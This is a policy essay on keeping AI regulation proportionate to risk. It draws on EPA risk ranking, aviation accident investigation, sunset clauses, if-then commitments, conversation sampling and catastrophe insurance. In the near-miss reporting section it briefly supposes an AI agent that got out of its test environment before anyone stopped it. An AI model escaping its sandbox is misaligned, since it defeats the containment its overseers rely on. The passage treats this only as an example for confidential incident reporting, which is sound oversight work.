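The best evidence on whether dramatic scenarios divert attention from AI's present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to human survival, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about how worried they were.

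Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms whichever headlines they read. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

The result is more convincing because Hoes does not seem to favour talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes her calling it "sci-fi doom". The essay argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too, though it accepts that people sometimes use one danger to dismiss another.

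Reading a few headlines influences people much less than years of news coverage does. The participants could also worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about bias, whereas a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on biological weapons has less time for hiring software, even if every member cares about both.

The number of laws gives little sign that catastrophic risks dominate the agenda. Only three states have laws on frontier developers, while nearly all have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent. But these totals do not show how much time each bill took. Committee calendars and staff records would be better evidence. If hearings on hiring software became rarer while a legislature was considering a frontier bill, and returned to normal after it passed, the critics would have evidence that the survey experiments could not refute.

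## Ways to keep rules in proportion to risk

People can disagree about which AI dangers lawmakers exaggerate and still agree on procedures for finding out. Most of the procedures proposed for AI predate it, and governments have already tried several on pollution, aircraft and chemical plants. The procedures correct different errors, and some have failed in ways that AI regulators could easily repeat.

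### Ranking the risks

An agency that deals with each problem as the public raises it never has to compare one hazard with another. The EPA first attempted a full comparison in 1986 and published it the next year as *Unfinished Business*. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) explains the method. About 75 managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They worked in four groups, covering cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as hazy views and damaged materials. They estimated the risk that remained under existing controls and did not try to add the four kinds of harm together.

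The EPA staff had less data for their ranking than they had hoped for. They knew a fair amount about some 30 hazardous air pollutants and almost nothing about hundreds of others. Those 30 might have accounted for a small part of the danger, or for most of it if the EPA had chosen to study the worst chemicals first. The staff had to use their judgement, so the ranking was based more on informed opinion than on measurement.

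The mismatch went beyond radon and hazardous waste. By the staff's estimates, the EPA was also doing little about large risks from pesticides and global warming, and a great deal about smaller ones from underground storage tanks. Its priorities matched opinion polls better than they matched the staff's estimates.

This does not prove that the effort was misplaced. Industrial water pollution seemed a fairly low risk partly because the EPA had worked hard to control it. Morgenstern had a better case on hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even without a long history of heavy spending. The staff also ranked problems without considering the cost of reducing them, which a cost-per-life comparison requires, or whether people had accepted the risks voluntarily.

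A ranking also depends on how officials divide the problems. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, notes that the EPA treated outdoor air pollution as three problems while Vermont treated it as one. Suppose outdoor air pollution kills 900 people a year and radon kills 400. Outdoor air pollution ranks first as a single problem, but if officials split it into three problems that kill 300 people each, radon ranks first. A ranking of AI harms could change in the same way if a state listed companion apps separately from general chatbots.

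Konisky reports that the study did not immediately change the EPA's spending, though its method spread to all ten of the agency's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities. In the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a panel of outside experts urged the agency to base its budget on risk wherever it had discretion. However, GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out that a dozen or so environmental laws, often with different standards, left the EPA little room to set priorities across all its work. Congress could have rewritten those laws, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Risk Analysis and Risk Management in Environmental Protection* (2005) describes little legislative activity on environmental risk analysis even in 2003–2004.

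### Expert bodies at a distance from politics

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court, wanted to give experts more of that power. He made the case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (Breyer, 1995), first published in 1993. He thought public misjudgement, overreaction by Congress and scientific uncertainty fed one another. The public demands action, Congress passes strict but inconsistent laws, and people who see the poor results lose trust and demand even stricter laws.

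At a waste dump in New Hampshire, the EPA wanted a company to spend another $9.3 million so that children could safely eat the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, although no children lived nearby. In another case, the EPA expected its rules on sewage sludge to save one life every five years. It had overlooked that people would burn more waste, which would have caused two deaths a year.

Breyer proposed a new civil-service career that would take officials through several agencies. The most experienced would form a small group in the White House budget office, with authority to compare programmes and make them consistent. According to Zubler's (1994) review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Senator Joe Biden called the approach "presumptuous and elitist" at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 1994. Breyer answered that voters and Congress can follow a few policy choices with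 published criteria more easily than many scattered decisions.

That answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge that experts would impose their own values. Zubler supports much of the plan but thinks Breyer underestimates the public, because workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately. Williams, in another review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, doubts that even a brilliant staff could neutralise interest groups, which Breyer hardly discusses. According to a 2016 Brookings essay, citizens struggle to tell whether regulators are acting in their interest, so administrative reform and better education about risk are unlikely to be enough. Moving decisions further from public view could make it even harder for citizens to tell.

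Kuran and Sunstein give more weight to public values, and would accept a policy that departs from the experts' ranking if people still wanted it after learning the facts. They propose a congressional committee that would rank risks and have authority over both laws and spending. Such a committee might have limited the size of Superfund. They also propose that outside scientists review the evidence behind new regulations, anonymously if necessary, because scientists too can be afraid to contradict a popular belief.

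Kuran and Sunstein also propose a public website that would give the probability of each risk, explain scientific disagreements and report what other countries do. It would publish both anonymous and non-anonymous surveys, and a large gap between their results would be a sign of a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein admit that many people would never visit the site.

Kuran and Sunstein's most doubtful suggestion concerns laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about a product. Twelve states had passed such laws. Kuran and Sunstein thought them at least as likely to do good as harm, but conceded that fear of a lawsuit could silence people who know of real dangers. This drawback is serious when the technology is new, because the first people to notice a hazard can seldom prove it.

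The federal government has not created Breyer's group, the committee or the website as proposed. The nearest equivalent is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has reviewed major regulations for the White House since 1981. In February 2025 President Trump extended its review to independent agencies such as the NRC. This lets the office consider a wider range of risks, but it also gives the president more influence over those agencies.

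### Weighing the costs

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to catch harms that a rule would cause but that nobody has pictured. In 1989 an airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and a small child without his own seat died. Accident investigators recommended requiring safety seats for the youngest passengers. Government analysts calculated that, because parents would have to buy an extra ticket, enough families would drive instead to cause more deaths than the seats would prevent. Kuran and Sunstein say this finding helped defeat the proposal.

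The analysis worked because officials had already drafted a proposal to check. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this need for an existing proposal is the main weakness of such analysis for catastrophes. Agencies choose what to regulate in response to courts, Congress, interest groups and recent accidents, and OIRA normally becomes involved only afterwards, so nobody has to calculate the cost when an agency ignores a danger.

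OIRA has sometimes taken the initiative. Under George W. Bush, its head, John Graham, sent agencies "prompt letters" about worthwhile measures they were neglecting. One of the first, in 2001, urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats, which cause heart disease but not accidents. The agency issued the rule in 2003. Under Barack Obama, Sunstein ran the office and had agencies look for old rules worth revising, an effort Livermore credits with substantial savings. Livermore has proposed a similar search for affordable ways to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The proposal, which has not been adopted, calls for public comments and extra staff.

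Even a willing office would find the risks hard to quantify. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes methods for cases where analysts have rival models and cannot reliably tell which is right. In one method, officials decide how much weight to give the worst case and assign the rest to the best case.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion. One model predicts no harm without the rule. The other predicts $10 billion of harm, which the rule would halve. The weighted losses, in billions, are

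without the rule: 10*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 10*w*

with the rule: 6*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w*

The rule is better if the weight *w* is above 0.2. An official who looked only at the worst case would always adopt it. The weight is a measure of how cautious officials want to be, not a probability, so two people who disagree can at least see what they disagree about.

The answer still depends on which models officials include. If they include one in which AI kills everyone and the rule slightly reduces the damage, the calculation will favor the rule at almost any weight they give that model. A vivid scenario can therefore distort this calculation too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that work on AI catastrophes usually handles uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios, without explicit probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes generating the scenarios systematically,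 which might at least keep officials from considering only those familiar from films.

Farber criticized White House guidance from 2003 that told agencies to present scenarios without explaining how to construct them. The Biden administration replaced the guidance in 2023, and the Trump administration restored it in 2025.

### Investigators who do not write the rules

Regulators who investigate an accident may find that their own rules contributed to it. Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from regulation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), fully independent since 1975, determines the probable cause of each crash and makes recommendations, but it cannot issue rules or fines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must reply to the board's recommendations but may refuse them. Lawyers may not use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

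Careful investigation can correct the public's first idea of what caused a disaster and help regulators address the right risk. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and the government tightened airport security. Four years later the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The FAA did not require airlines to make such vapour less flammable until 2008, 12 years after the explosion.

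Accident investigators do not have to weigh the costs of their recommendations, as the one on child seats shows. The accidents they study can also be an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong, so aviation collects reports of near misses too. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA, just as the warnings after Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

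NASA has collected confidential reports of pilots' mistakes since 1976. It has no power to punish pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Like AI incident databases, these reports are good for discovering hazards but not for measuring them.

AI has no equivalent of either system. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. An NTSB for AI would need a secure legal basis and a legal right to records of what agents did, which companies would have to keep. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly on the NTSB's model, to study major computer intrusions. The board could not force companies to give evidence, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation.

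Near-miss reporting would be cheaper to start. A confidential system could accept reports that California's law may not require, such as one about an agent that got out of its test environment before anyone stopped it. Legislators would have to decide how much to protect companies that file reports, since reporting should not let a company escape a penalty for recklessness.

### Rules with dates attached

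Legislators can keep a strict rule from outlasting the evidence for it by requiring a review on a set date, or by letting the rule expire unless they renew it.

Reviews can also make rules stricter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, at first required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also required them to reassess the controls at least every four years. As evidence of the damage grew, governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought most of the deadlines forward to 1996.

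Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a three-year measure, after insurers had stopped covering terrorism, but has renewed it four times. By contrast, federal security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, and inspectors lost their authority. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the rules, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

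Even a high chance of renewal gives limited protection. If a useful rule expires every five years and has an 85% chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving four renewals is

0.85⁴ = 0.52,

or about even. Expiry is a reasonable default when a rule is expensive and easy to restore. For a rare disaster, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in place is safer, because public interest may be lowest after many quiet years. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several energy agencies, including the NRC, to put expiry dates on many of their rules, only a year away for existing ones unless officials extended them. That gives them little time to distinguish a useless rule from one that has prevented accidents.

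California has adopted a modest review of its AI rules. From January 2027, a state department must advise legislators every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Legislators do not have to follow the advice.

### Rules that wait for agreed evidence

Another approach is to agree on a response before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI safety, described such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. One example is that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer must protect it against theft before continuing. People who doubt that the danger will arrive can accept such a rule, since it should require little of them if they are right. Setting the trigger in advance also makes it harder to overreact to the first frightening demonstration.

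Waiting can be dangerous when a harm grows quickly. If the harm doubles every six months, and officials need a year to collect evidence and another to bring a rule into force, it will be 16 times as large by then. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that high standards of evidence can also be used to delay regulation, as tobacco companies used them. The companies that rules would restrict hold much of the evidence about AI, so the three want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents.

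A trigger for stricter safeguards can place the burden of proof on the developer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not established that the model would do so. Acting without waiting for proof of danger reduces the delay, but Anthropic wrote this rule itself, and a company can change its own rules when they become inconvenient.

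An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that officials should start from harms and work back to causes, whereas triggers based on a model's abilities work forward to possible harms. Long conversations, for instance, can weaken a chatbot's safety training. The essay compares the focus on abilities with the response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, where the government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences although weak public services had also contributed to the deaths. The criticism is fair for chatbots but works less well for biological weapons, because a government that waited for the harm would act too late. Legislators could use tests of ability to trigger rules on catastrophic risks, and measured harm to trigger rules on everyday use.

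### Measuring harms that nobody reports

Most of these procedures depend on better evidence than governments now have about AI.

| Evidence | Adopted in other fields | Adopted for AI | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with usage figures | Airline accidents per flight | Collisions and miles for self-driving test cars in California | The same for chatbots and agents |
| Near misses | NASA's confidential reports | Voluntary databases | Protected reporting by AI companies |
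| Unreported harms | Crime surveys, tests for housing discrimination | Audits of hiring software in New York City | Random sampling of conversations |
| Insurers' prices | Nuclear plants, terrorism | Some commercial policies | Compulsory cover for frontier developers |

Usage figures help only if companies count use and incidents consistently. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, assembled 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products for a tool that helps designers anticipate harm. The records up to October 2024 contain 346 incidents and 9,688 products, and the later ones contain 1,688 incidents and 755 products. The ratio of incidents to products is about 60 times higher in the later records, probably because the researchers gathered far fewer of the later products. They do not calculate this ratio, but a regulator who divided news reports by whatever usage figures were available could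 mistake a similar gap in the data for a real rise in the incident rate.

Random sampling avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to report. If inspectors check *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous reply, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, they would need to check 30,000 and find none. That is practical for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though inspectors would need strict privacy rules and a definition of "dangerous" that all reviewers apply the same way.

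Some harms can be detected only by comparing cases. American housing officials have long sent pairs of testers who differ only in race to see whether landlords treat them differently. A regulator could test a credit-scoring model the same way, with applications that are identical except for the postcode.

A legal duty to look for hidden harm does not guarantee that companies will comply. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have been breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide that it does not cover their software.

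### Insurers as regulators

Insurers have to pay for accidents, so they have reason to prevent them. They can inspect companies, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

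Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Fear of lawsuits is a weak restraint in these cases, because a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it. Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout expects a broader requirement that also covered routine claims to work less well.

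Nuclear power offers a precedent. American reactor owners insure one another's plants through a mutual company, which bases premiums partly on safety inspections. An owner who runs a plant badly therefore pays more, even without an accident.

Pricing insurance against AI catastrophes would be much harder, because there are no past losses. *Dark Speculation* points out that insurers already estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, but to set a price they also need the probability of a loss. For a $10 billion policy, the expected annual payout is $1 million if the chance of a full claim each year is 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 100. An insurer with no evidence to choose between these figures would probably charge a high price, exclude the risk or copy its competitors. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI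 from ordinary business policies.

A $10 billion insurance policy would cover only 2% of a $500 billion disaster, and no policy could compensate anyone after human extinction. Insurers also pay nothing for harms that nobody traces, so a lender's premium could stay low even if its credit-scoring model had wrongly rejected many applicants.
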